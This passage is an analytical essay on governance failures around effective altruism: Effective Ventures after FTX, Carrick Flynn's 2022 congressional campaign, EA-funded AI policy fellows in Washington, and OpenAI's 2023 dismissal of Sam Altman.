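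The new British trustees brought more business experience. Lincoln Quirk had co-founded a money-transfer company, and Patrick Gruban was an entrepreneur. *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board* (2024) notes that he had publicly criticised EV's board. The third, Eli Rose, was a 30-year-old grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. The average age of the board rose only from about 36 to 39, so EV evidently did not think youth had been the problem.

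In November 2023 the boards decided to turn every project into an independent organisation and to take on no new ones. Robinson explained that most projects wanted to leave, and that independence would stop one project's legal troubles from spreading to the rest. Robinson also said that the trustees already gave EV more time than most charity trustees give, yet each project got less attention than its own board would have given it. These reasons are largely structural, and experienced trustees would have struggled with the same arrangement. But the trustees had let the arrangement grow for a decade, and more experienced ones might have asked earlier why a research group and a grantmaking fund should be liable for each other's debts.

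Wytham Abbey is a harder case to judge. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) records that EV bought the house in April 2022, later wrote £8.6 million off its value, and sold it for £6 million in November 2025. The trustees blame a fall in the property market. Judging the purchase by the loss risks outcome bias, because a buyer in early 2022 could not have known what the house would sell for three years later. A fairer question is whether a charity of that size should have tied up so much money in one building, regardless of what happened to the price.

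### A pattern of weak institutions

James Fodor, a long-standing member of the movement, argued in November 2022 that FTX was the latest case in a pattern. He wrote that many EA organisations had begun as ad hoc groups of like-minded people with very ambitious goals but relatively little career experience, and had therefore set up poor systems of oversight, audit and accountability.

He also blamed the movement's tastes, saying that its members liked talking about philosophy and careers and found governance dull. They had copied the start-up habit of finding clever people who shared their values, giving them money and leaving them alone, and they relied on trust between people who were often friends or couples. This explanation is distinct from inexperience, because a novice who takes governance seriously can hire an accountant, and an experienced person who finds it dull may still neglect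 it.

Fodor lists six lapses. The earliest is the theft of more than $100,000 in 2009 from the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Any small charity where few people watch the accounts runs that risk, so the theft is weak evidence of a problem specific to EA. Inexperience better explains the inadequate financial records at 80,000 Hours in 2018, because keeping such records is a routine skill that the staff evidently did not have.

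He cites reports of unhealthy power relations and weak oversight at MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, between 2015 and 2017, and similar reports about Leverage Research, a group on the edge of the movement, between 2017 and 2019. Experience does not stop leaders from abusing their power, although an independent board might. He also points to loose rules at FTX and the Future Fund on conflicts of interest between funders and the groups they paid. The Charity Commission later found a similar problem at EV.

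His remaining example is the Centre for Effective Altruism between 2016 and 2019, where he cites poor records, rapid executive turnover and too little board oversight. Both the centre and 80,000 Hours belonged to the charity that became EV. MacAskill was a trustee throughout those years, and Beckstead was one until April 2019. They presumably knew about these problems, yet the charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Robinson believes the boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed but had mostly not carried them out. People who put off a problem they know about lack time or interest more than knowledge, so low regard for governance probably explains more at EV than inexperience does. The two are connected, since people who have been through a bad audit tend to take more interest in audits.

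Fodor admitted that he had no data on whether such failures were more common in EA than in comparable movements. Without that comparison, his list shows that young EA organisations often had weak institutions, but not that more experienced people would have built stronger ones in the same circumstances.

### The reforms and what they taught

In October 2024 Robinson published a long account of what EV had changed. He had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and, before that, a consultant at Bain. EV had hired chief executives, in-house lawyers and more experienced finance staff. It had introduced written declarations of interests, and its boards now asked about conflicts at every vote. It now checked the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. It gave more weight to operational experience and less to philosophy when choosing trustees. Robinson says that EV, on its own initiative,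 made all the reforms the Commission mentions.

He concluded that EA organisations often underrate experience compared with intelligence and commitment to the movement's values. His clearest example is accounting, where established practice works well and a clever generalist gains nothing by reinventing it. He made an exception for jobs such as deciding which causes to fund, where he thinks shared values matter more.

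After the collapse, EV restricted what its staff and trustees could say in public because its lawyers warned that any statement carried serious legal risk. Robinson says this policy damaged trust in the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, who tried several times to publish something about FTX. When EV's managers later asked the lawyers to explain their reasoning, they often found that the advice had been too broad. But the managers had chosen the lawyers in a hurry and lacked the legal experience to challenge them sooner. A more experienced client would probably have loosened the policy earlier, although Robinson remains unsure whether adopting it was a mistake.

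Some evidence against Robinson comes from people who knew EV's problems well. One of them had wanted EV to hire more outside experts and, to support his case, made a spreadsheet of every major problem he knew of and whether experts from outside EA had helped. He was disappointed to find that the experts had done better in some cases, but people from the movement had done better in about as many. A second person did a similar exercise and also got mixed results. Robinson replied that he wanted more weight on experience at the margin and did not think experts were always better.

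The spreadsheet is the closest thing in this case to a real comparison, but it is unpublished, and another participant in the discussion pointed out a flaw. If EV called in experts only after insiders had created a problem, the experts were working inside a structure that did not suit them. Their record is then weak evidence of what they would have achieved if they had been there from the start.

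Robinson also doubts that EV's new donor checks would have exposed FTX, because the screening service EV uses relies mainly on past legal cases and published reports of wrongdoing, and Bankman-Fried had no such record in 2021. He thinks detecting the fraud would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. Even an audit might not have been enough, since Temasek had read audited accounts and did not detect the fraud.

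The main reforms seem to have lasted. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns Effective Ventures Foundation* shows that the British charity filed its 2022 accounts 159 days late, during the crisis, and its 2023 and 2024 accounts on time. In its report for the year to June 2025, signed in January 2026, Effective Ventures describes a register of conflicts of interest and board meetings that open with a request to disclose any new ones. Its auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion. But this was an easier test than 2022, because the charity was winding down and its income had fallen to £12.1 million. The Centre for the Governance of AI had left in November 2024 and 80,000 Hours in March 2025, so their practices now matter more than those of Effective Ventures.

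Open Philanthropy provided about 63% of the British charity's donations and grants that year and employed Rose, one of the charity's three trustees. Trustees had also held positions with a large donor in 2022. The charity now discloses the connection and has procedures for managing it, as an experienced board would insist, but disclosure does not make the charity less dependent on the donor. Robinson regards this as a trade-off, because people who know the movement well enough to govern its charities often work for its funders.

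### The missing public investigation

EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. They found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. EV published that conclusion but has said it will not release further details, to protect people who spoke in confidence and to preserve legal privilege. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

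Kagan, who had left EV's American board in 2023, thought this was far too little. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she wrote that she had resigned over "significant disagreements" with the board and with EA's leaders about their conduct before and after the collapse. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reforms or investigations once the fraud came out. She called the Mintz inquiry narrow and mostly about EV's legal exposure, and wanted an outside investigation of the whole movement's mistakes, with public results.

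Her account carries weight because she was an insider, although she gives no details. Rob Bensinger, who had also called for an investigation, asked someone involved in EA's response why nobody had carried one out. This person blamed overwork, legal advice, old confidentiality agreements and the fear that a court might demand the investigators' notes. The person also thought that many leaders believed they already knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting.

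Another participant in the discussion of Kagan's post argued that an investigation would teach little, because it would mostly show how well rumours had spread. No bank, he said, would rely on rumours to detect fraud. He preferred to adopt the controls used by listed companies, and said that very few people in EA had any experience of managing fraud risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that rumour was still the movement's main defence, and that a careful history of how it had failed might persuade people to build something better. Someone else objected that "rumour" was the wrong word for former colleagues' first-hand accounts of dishonesty.

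Robinson opposed a further investigation on practical grounds. The people with the most to tell had legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet, and an investigator who promised them anonymity could not publish enough detail to restore trust. He also expected sceptics to distrust an investigator from within the movement, and members to find an outsider's conclusions unconvincing. These difficulties are real, but they apply less to a modest chronology of who received which warning and how they responded, which some leaders could have supplied themselves.

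Such a chronology would matter a great deal for the charge of inexperience. If a leader heard the warnings of 2018 and took them for an ordinary quarrel between founders, inexperience would be a fair explanation, because someone who had seen more companies might have read them better. If the leader thought Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest and backed him anyway because he could give so much, that would be a failure of ethics or of judgement about risk, which experience on charity boards would not necessarily have prevented. The leader may also never have received the warnings in a form that anyone could have acted on. The Mintz finding is compatible with all three possibilities, because it concerns knowledge of the fraud, and the Charity Commission's report does not discuss the warnings.

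## The Flynn campaign and the first advocates in Washington, 2022 to 2023

Six months before FTX failed, Sam Bankman-Fried tried to get Carrick Flynn, a 35-year-old researcher new to politics, into Congress. Flynn ran in the May 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district, a new seat south-west of Portland. Most of his support came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried largely funded and that spent more than $11 million on the race. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Flynn came second of nine, with half as many votes as the winner, Andrea Salinas.

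Flynn had studied the risks of AI for years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but he ran on preventing pandemics, another EA cause, and AI hardly came up. The race is still relevant to the charge of inexperience because both he and the movement were new to elections. Klee, a blogger sympathetic to EA, wrote that the movement had "spectacularly fumbled its first foray into electoral politics".

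### The candidates and the money

Flynn grew up poor in the small Oregon town of Vernonia. He went to Yale Law School, worked abroad on human rights, did research at Oxford and Georgetown, and moved back to Oregon in 2020. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022) traced his connections to Bankman-Fried through EA. Flynn had helped write a pandemic plan that made it into a White House proposal, but Congress left it out of the 2021 infrastructure bill, and he wanted a seat to revive it.

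Flynn's former boss at Oxford, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, was by then making biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. In a personal post on EA's online forum, *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*, he urged readers to give Flynn the legal maximum. He told them to donate if they thought a win for Flynn would do more good than $50 million in donations. Flynn's campaign raised about $1.15 million in all, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*.

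The super PAC spent about ten times as much. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which compiles federal filings, lists $10,452,690 in support of Flynn and $935,705 against Salinas. House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, added $939,477, according to ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race*. A third group, Justice Unites Us, spent about $846,000, which was more than Salinas had raised by April, according to OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster. Salinas also had outside help, including about $1 million from BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus.

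Salinas won 36.8% of the vote (26,101 of 70,979) and Flynn won 18.4% (13,052), according to the state's *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022). She led in all five counties, including the one where Flynn lived. Outside groups had spent about $1,000 for every vote he received.

Andrea Salinas had a long political record. She had worked for a US senator and two members of the US House, then as a lobbyist on health and the environment, and had spent five years in the Oregon House (Stites and Brynelson, 2022, *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district*). The state's largest labour group, a former governor and Senator Elizabeth Warren all endorsed her.

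### What the campaign got wrong

The most useful criticism comes from Greenough, a local Democratic organiser who supported Salinas and explained the result to EA members on their forum. She wrote that Flynn remained "an enigma to the voters", although his advertisements often ran three times in an hour of television. His website claimed he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs to save children's lives", and people asked her how he had done it and with whom. When a leaked Supreme Court draft made abortion a major issue in the race, he promised to defend reproductive rights but did not explain how.

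The campaign could have avoided these errors. An experienced manager would have cut or explained the claim about the billion dollars and prepared a fuller answer on abortion. *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s congressional bid*, a retrospective by one of Flynn's donors, attributes some damaging misstatements to a lack of practice at talking like a politician.

The donor also mentions that Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. Flynn had lived overseas for much of that time. No campaign could change his record, but voting records are public, so an experienced team would have expected the attack and prepared a reply.

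Flynn's lack of local support was also partly the campaign's fault. Greenough found fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. Someone who had run a congressional race before would probably have spent the first weeks looking for local donors and endorsements, although four months is a short time to build local support.

### What the super PAC got wrong

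Because of the ban on coordination, Flynn did not control most of the advertising about him. According to Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon’s New Seat* (2022), a rival's campaign asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate whether Flynn's team had given Protect Our Future video footage before making the footage public. Flynn's campaign and the PAC both denied this, and the campaign produced evidence that the footage had been public for weeks. The campaign also told the East Oregonian that it had not talked with the PAC (*Oregon congressional candidate has attracted $6M from national PACs*, 2022).

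The PAC therefore decided how much to advertise. Salem Reporter's *House Democrats’ PAC buys ads for Carrick Flynn in CD6* described the advertisements as "inescapable" on local television by April. In one, the mayor of Tualatin vouched for Flynn, whom he had never met in person. The PAC also chose to attack Salinas in the last week. Greenough called the attacks clearly false, citing an advertisement that treated a $250 donation from a drug company in 2018 as financing Salinas's campaign. Flynn could have objected in public, but he could not privately ask the PAC to stop.

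The way the money reached Oregon also raised suspicion. Justice Unites Us described itself as a group that supports Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, but by the end of May it had spent money on only one candidate, Flynn, who is white. Its sole donor was Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022). Because the group began spending in April, it did not have to name its donor until three days after the vote. It then named a health care charity that knew nothing about the donation, and called this a "typo" when the newspaper asked. Inexperience doesn't explain the delay well, since short-lived committees often use this reporting gap and whoever set this one up evidently knew the rules.

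Experienced people ran House Majority PAC. It rarely takes sides in primaries, but it backed Flynn as a step towards keeping the Democrats' majority. Six of his rivals condemned the decision in a joint statement, and Oregon's Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". Willamette Week asked five of the other candidates whom they would vote for if they couldn't vote for themselves, and none chose Flynn (*Candidates for Oregon’s New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing*, 2022).

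House Majority PAC's support for Flynn may be poor evidence that experienced Democrats made the same mistake as EA's donors. Bankman-Fried had given the PAC $6 million, which became public only on 20 April, and rivals suspected that it backed Flynn in return. If they were right, the PAC's managers may have cared more about Bankman-Fried's money than about Flynn's chances.

### Whether a better campaign would have won

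To win, Flynn would have needed a quarter of Salinas's voters, about 6,500 people, to switch to him. A clearer website and better answers might have won over some of them, but probably not that many.

Flynn's larger handicaps were that he had only recently returned to the state, had no local record and few political allies, and was backed by a famous billionaire's money. No campaign manager could have changed this in four months. The money also helped him, because few voters would otherwise have heard of him. A forum participant who grew up in the district thought that because Flynn had not defined himself, voters defined him by the apparent backing of the cryptocurrency industry. OPB (2024) later cited the race as evidence that outside spending "only goes so far with Portland-area Democrats".

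*Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid* argues that Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. It notes that Bankman-Fried also backed candidates elsewhere who had more political experience, and that several had won or were likely to win, even though their opponents also called them tools of the cryptocurrency industry. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the PAC spent more than five times as much on Flynn as on Lucy McBath of Georgia, who was already in Congress. The paper suggests that voters probably don't react very differently to $2 million and $10 million. In Oregon, though, the record sum was itself a major news story.

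Two other experienced candidates in Oregon finished well behind Flynn. Teresa Alonso Leon, a sitting state representative, won 6.5% of the vote, and Loretta Smith, a former county commissioner, won 10%. Salinas had endorsements and a donor network as well as experience, so it is hard to say how much her experience helped by itself.

Inexperience did hurt Flynn, but mostly because voters and local leaders wanted a record he did not have, and the campaign could not make up for that by hiring skilled staff. An experienced adviser might instead have changed the choice of candidate or the decision to spend so much on one candidate.

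Even that decision is easy to judge too harshly after the result. A donor who replied to the forum post *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* had spoken to two members of the campaign team and read about the district before giving. He thought Flynn's chances "weren't great" but still considered the donation a strong opportunity. Some others were less careful and argued that the race must be close because a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about 50% each, though those odds may only have meant that nobody knew who would win.

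Greenough suggested that the donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas. When Greenough asked her, Salinas said she would welcome advice from Flynn or other experts. Flynn gave $2,900 to Salinas's general election campaign, and Salinas won. One forum participant doubted that lobbying Salinas could have made as much difference as electing Flynn, but lobbying does not require a candidate with strong local ties.

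### Fellows and advisers in Washington

EA's donors had more success when they paid for people to advise politicians. A Politico investigation from October 2023, summarised in Fortune by Lazzaro (2023), found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Such fellows are specialists whom an outside funder pays to work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

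Politico returned to the subject at the end of the year in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which describes the newcomers as overwhelmingly young graduates of top universities. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico he had heard that the newcomers had trouble getting through to people, who found them "out-of-touch and arrogant". He said they asked for huge changes instead of "modest, concrete things". An anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher said frightening talk can impress a policymaker for two meetings, but the policymaker forgets it if the advocate never brings "something they can do about it".

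Yet the same article describes these people as dominating Washington's approach to AI. Staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had chosen to help him investigate AI. RAND, a long-established think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. According to Politico, RAND played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI that October.

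Both descriptions can be true because gaining access and passing a law are different tasks. A funder can give a busy senator free help on a subject that few other staff understand. A think tank can help write an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. A law needs a majority, and advocates usually have to bargain to get one.

The advocates also benefited from starting early and facing almost no organised opposition, neither of which depended on political skill. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of EA, said that groups such as Open Philanthropy began building their network nearly ten years earlier, "when it wasn't on anyone's radar".

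There is stronger evidence that the advocates gained access to politicians than that they changed policy. Senator Mike Rounds, whose office had two AI staffers funded by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies, told reporters that AI-made biological weapons kept him up at night, but he did not want to significantly slow American AI companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. The evidence that the advocates were naive is also uneven, because Hanson was passing on rumours and several of the other critics were anonymous. Some of their requests were concrete, though ambitious, such as reporting rules for advanced models and licences for AI firms.

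Some of the people described in the reports disputed parts of them. Hammond denied that concern about extreme risks was a ploy to distract lawmakers from present harms such as racial bias, and said that those who raised it believed what they were saying. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that critics had once derided the organisation's pandemic work as speculative, and that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be limited. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that placed fellows in government, faced a complaint that its fellows worked on policies in which its funders had an interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, it replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology.

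None of these replies addresses the charge that the newcomers did not understand Washington. The best defence on that point came from Zach Graves, the executive director of Hammond's foundation, who was sceptical of EA's ideas. He told Politico that "it's not a bad early effort" compared with some people who had spent many years and more money trying to influence the city.

The advocates missed at least one chance to build an alliance. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with an interest in AI, wondered why so few of the tech-funded groups that warned him about catastrophe also asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. An experienced lobbyist might have offered to support him on that issue in return for his help on catastrophic risk. But some of EA's allies, including Hammond, considered such issues a distraction, so they might have rejected the bargain even if they had thought of it.

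Election spending did not guarantee agreement either. Protect Our Future spent about $1 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina in her 2022 primary. In October 2023, as the senior Democrat on a House science subcommittee, she called dramatic AI risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". She had not broken a promise, because the PAC had said it was backing candidates who took pandemics seriously.

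By the following year the advocates faced stronger opposition. A later Politico report, quoted on the EA Forum in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, describes a loose campaign against strict AI rules by IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lieu, by then co-chair of the House AI task force, was still unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. He told Politico that before legislating he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". A more experienced lobbyist would have expected that question, but answering it also required evidence about AI that the advocates may not have had.

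## How OpenAI's board decided to dismiss Sam Altman, 2023

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a single tax-exempt charity. Its founders thought a charity could develop AI free of the profit motive, according to *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), but it soon needed more money than donors would give. In May 2026, Altman testified at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning the charity's mission. Altman said he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable sources, when the work called for hundreds of millions and later billions (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). After Musk left the board in February 2018, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors such as Microsoft.

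Investors could earn a capped profit but had no vote on who ran the company. In a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the campaign Not For Private Gain explained that the charity's board kept full management control of the subsidiary, which had agreed to put OpenAI's mission first. A majority of the charity's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, the staff or anyone else. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, calls the discretion OpenAI gave its board "outsized".

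The directors still depended on the chief executive for information. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure could work only if OpenAI's managers told the board what they were doing.

### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* uses tax filings and archived web pages to trace how it shrank. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, a technology investor, resigned in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, left in July to run for president. Nobody replaced them, although in 2018 the board had added Adam D'Angelo just two months after Musk left.

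Loeber wondered whether the remaining directors had deadlocked over new appointments. A commenter on his timeline said they had, citing reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. If so, Altman and Brockman share the blame for the empty seats, because they were two of the six directors who could not agree.

The departures also reduced the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from five of nine to four of six. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so the other four directors all had to agree. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was "obviously friendly" with him.

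The board therefore lost some of its most experienced members just before its hardest decision, but it would probably not have dismissed Altman if they had stayed. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. Zilis's position is hard to guess. She testified that she had objected strongly when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board, but after Altman's dismissal she sent him a message of support, saying she had no idea what was going on.

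### The four who voted

Critics often describe the directors who dismissed Altman as an inexperienced board of effective altruists. The description fits Helen Toner best, since she had worked at Open Philanthropy and had been a director for two years. Tasha McCauley was also close to the movement, and both women advised the Centre for the Governance of AI. But McCauley had served on OpenAI's board for five years and had recent experience of a crisis at Effective Ventures.

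The description fits D'Angelo and Sutskever badly. D'Angelo ran Quora, had been Facebook's chief technology officer, and had served on OpenAI's board for more than five years. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and had sat on its board since at least 2017. In *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, Trautman and Foster (2025) attribute the dismissal to "three independent directors". This leaves out Sutskever, whose vote was necessary and who had supplied much of the evidence.

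Loeber was more worried about conflicts of interest. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly relied on OpenAI's technology and partly competed with the company, and Loeber thought he should have resigned from the board when he started work on it. Loeber also thought that two directors who sat on the same outside advisory board were too likely to vote together. An experienced chair would probably have dealt with D'Angelo's conflict before it became an embarrassment, but the chair was Brockman, who sided with Altman in November.

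### The screenshots and the memo

The decision started when Sutskever contacted Toner to confide his worries about Altman, according to her video testimony described in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He then discussed them with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

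He got most or all of them from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had complaints of her own. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati objected to "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. She had apparently shared it with him. So at least one senior manager had tried to raise problems in the ordinary way a year before anyone went to the board.

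Sutskever turned the material into a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a second memo criticising Brockman. He testified that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in an email designed to disappear, because he feared a leak. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

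Toner had her own dispute with Altman. In October 2023 she had published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed removing her from the board with Altman and at one point supported the idea. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested Toner resign, and that this director denied saying so. The directors could check Altman's story without alerting anyone, since the person he said had made the suggestion was one of them.

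The dispute also gave them a reason to hurry. If Toner had left, the other three would have been a majority of the remaining five directors, but one new director on Altman's side would have left them one vote short of a majority.

On 16 November the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day they told him that he had not been consistently candid with them and refused to explain further. Altman testified that he was shocked and warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. Lopatto and Field (2026) quote him as telling the directors, "this is a terrible way to execute it". They answered that it was too late to stop. The public statement, as Fortune quoted it, gave the same reason and added only that Altman's lack of candour was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". Minutes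 later, the directors removed Brockman from the board.

Toner confirmed in her testimony that the board had done little beforehand to test its case. Neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side. The directors had not looked at the two men's personnel files or consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

### Sutskever on the board's inexperience

The most direct evidence for the charge of inexperience comes from Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him to assess the process that led to the removal of Altman and Brockman. He said it had been rushed, and when she asked why, he answered, "I think it was rushed because the board was inexperienced." She asked what the board was inexperienced in, and he said "board matters".

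She also went through the memo with him. It claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he had not asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, which Murati had told him too, and it had not occurred to him to check. The memo recommended that the directors talk to several named colleagues, but he did not know whether they had, and he remembered no discussion of it. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand claims should be investigated further.

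There are reasons to discount these answers. OpenAI was a defendant, and a story about a hasty, inexperienced board suited it better than one about a dishonest chief executive. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left in 2024, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He had also seen little of Toner and McCauley during 2023, so he was poorly placed to judge their work as directors.

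But in his other answers he did not seem to be trying to please OpenAI. He confirmed that he had believed the memo's accusation of lying and had wanted Altman gone. Asked by Eddy, he said he had since learned no facts that changed his view of an episode in the memo. His criticism of the board also applied to himself, as one of its longest-serving members, although he may have been thinking of the others.

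His claim that the process was rushed is credible, because Toner's testimony about the missing steps supports it. His claim that inexperience was the reason is an opinion, which he stated in one sentence without an example. His reason for keeping the memo from Altman suggests another explanation. People who believe that the target of an inquiry can stop it once he hears of it will try to finish quickly, however experienced they are.

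The deposition also makes the failure to check the memo look clearer than it was. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision, so they had heard directly from the memo's main source. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati later confirmed one of her stories in testimony, saying Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said she had asked Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and that his account did not match Altman's. Sutskever had put this episode in his memo without speaking to Kwon, though doing so might well have strengthened his case. Murati had no first-hand knowledge, however, to support the rumours about Y Combinator and Stripe.

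### What the directors held against Altman

Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause". Her best-known example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report that this did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". But it convinced her that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes the launch as one example of a broader pattern of secrecy that Toner alleged. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she told the same story in an interview two years before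 the trial.

Zilis supports her on this point, testifying that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the launch. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her. But the timing helps test the charge of inexperience, because Hoffman and Hurd were still directors in November 2022. If Zilis is right, having a famous investor and a former congressman on the board did not get it any more notice of the launch.

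Another complaint concerned OpenAI's fund for investing in start-ups. According to Field and Lopatto's summary of the testimony, Altman's lack of candour about his interest in this fund was the main reason for the dismissal. Altman testified that he had held a formal position in it temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. This may answer a suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it does not address the complaint that he had not told the directors.

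McCauley described three "buckets of concerns": lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from OpenAI's senior managers. She said Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that McCauley thought his deceptions had fostered a culture of lying at the company. She also testified that other people were copying him.

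Altman denied all this, saying under cross-examination that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he disagreed with the former colleagues who had called him dishonest. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so it did not decide whether Altman had deceived his directors.

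Toner and McCauley lost their seats because of the vote, so they have an obvious interest in defending it. But Murati, who wanted Altman back within days of his dismissal, also testified that he had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Four former colleagues, two of them senior executives, made similar complaints under oath, so the board probably had serious trouble getting reliable information, whatever Altman intended. Experience on other boards would not by itself have solved this problem, although an experienced director might have insisted sooner on reports from people other than the chief executive.

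### The review by WilmerHale

After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors arranged an outside review. The directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. OpenAI (2023) announced that the committee had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents.

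In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's mixed findings. The firm found that the old board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without giving key stakeholders advance notice, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

The firm found that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding leaves open whether the dismissal was wise, because the board could dismiss a chief executive whenever it lost trust in him, even if his conduct did not require it. Taylor also told reporters that the board had acted in good faith.

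WilmerHale found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, though many accounts assume that they did. The abstract of Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, for example, mentions AI safety as the rationale offered. The two views can be reconciled, because directors who care about safety may dismiss an executive whose reports they cannot believe, including those about safety reviews, without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

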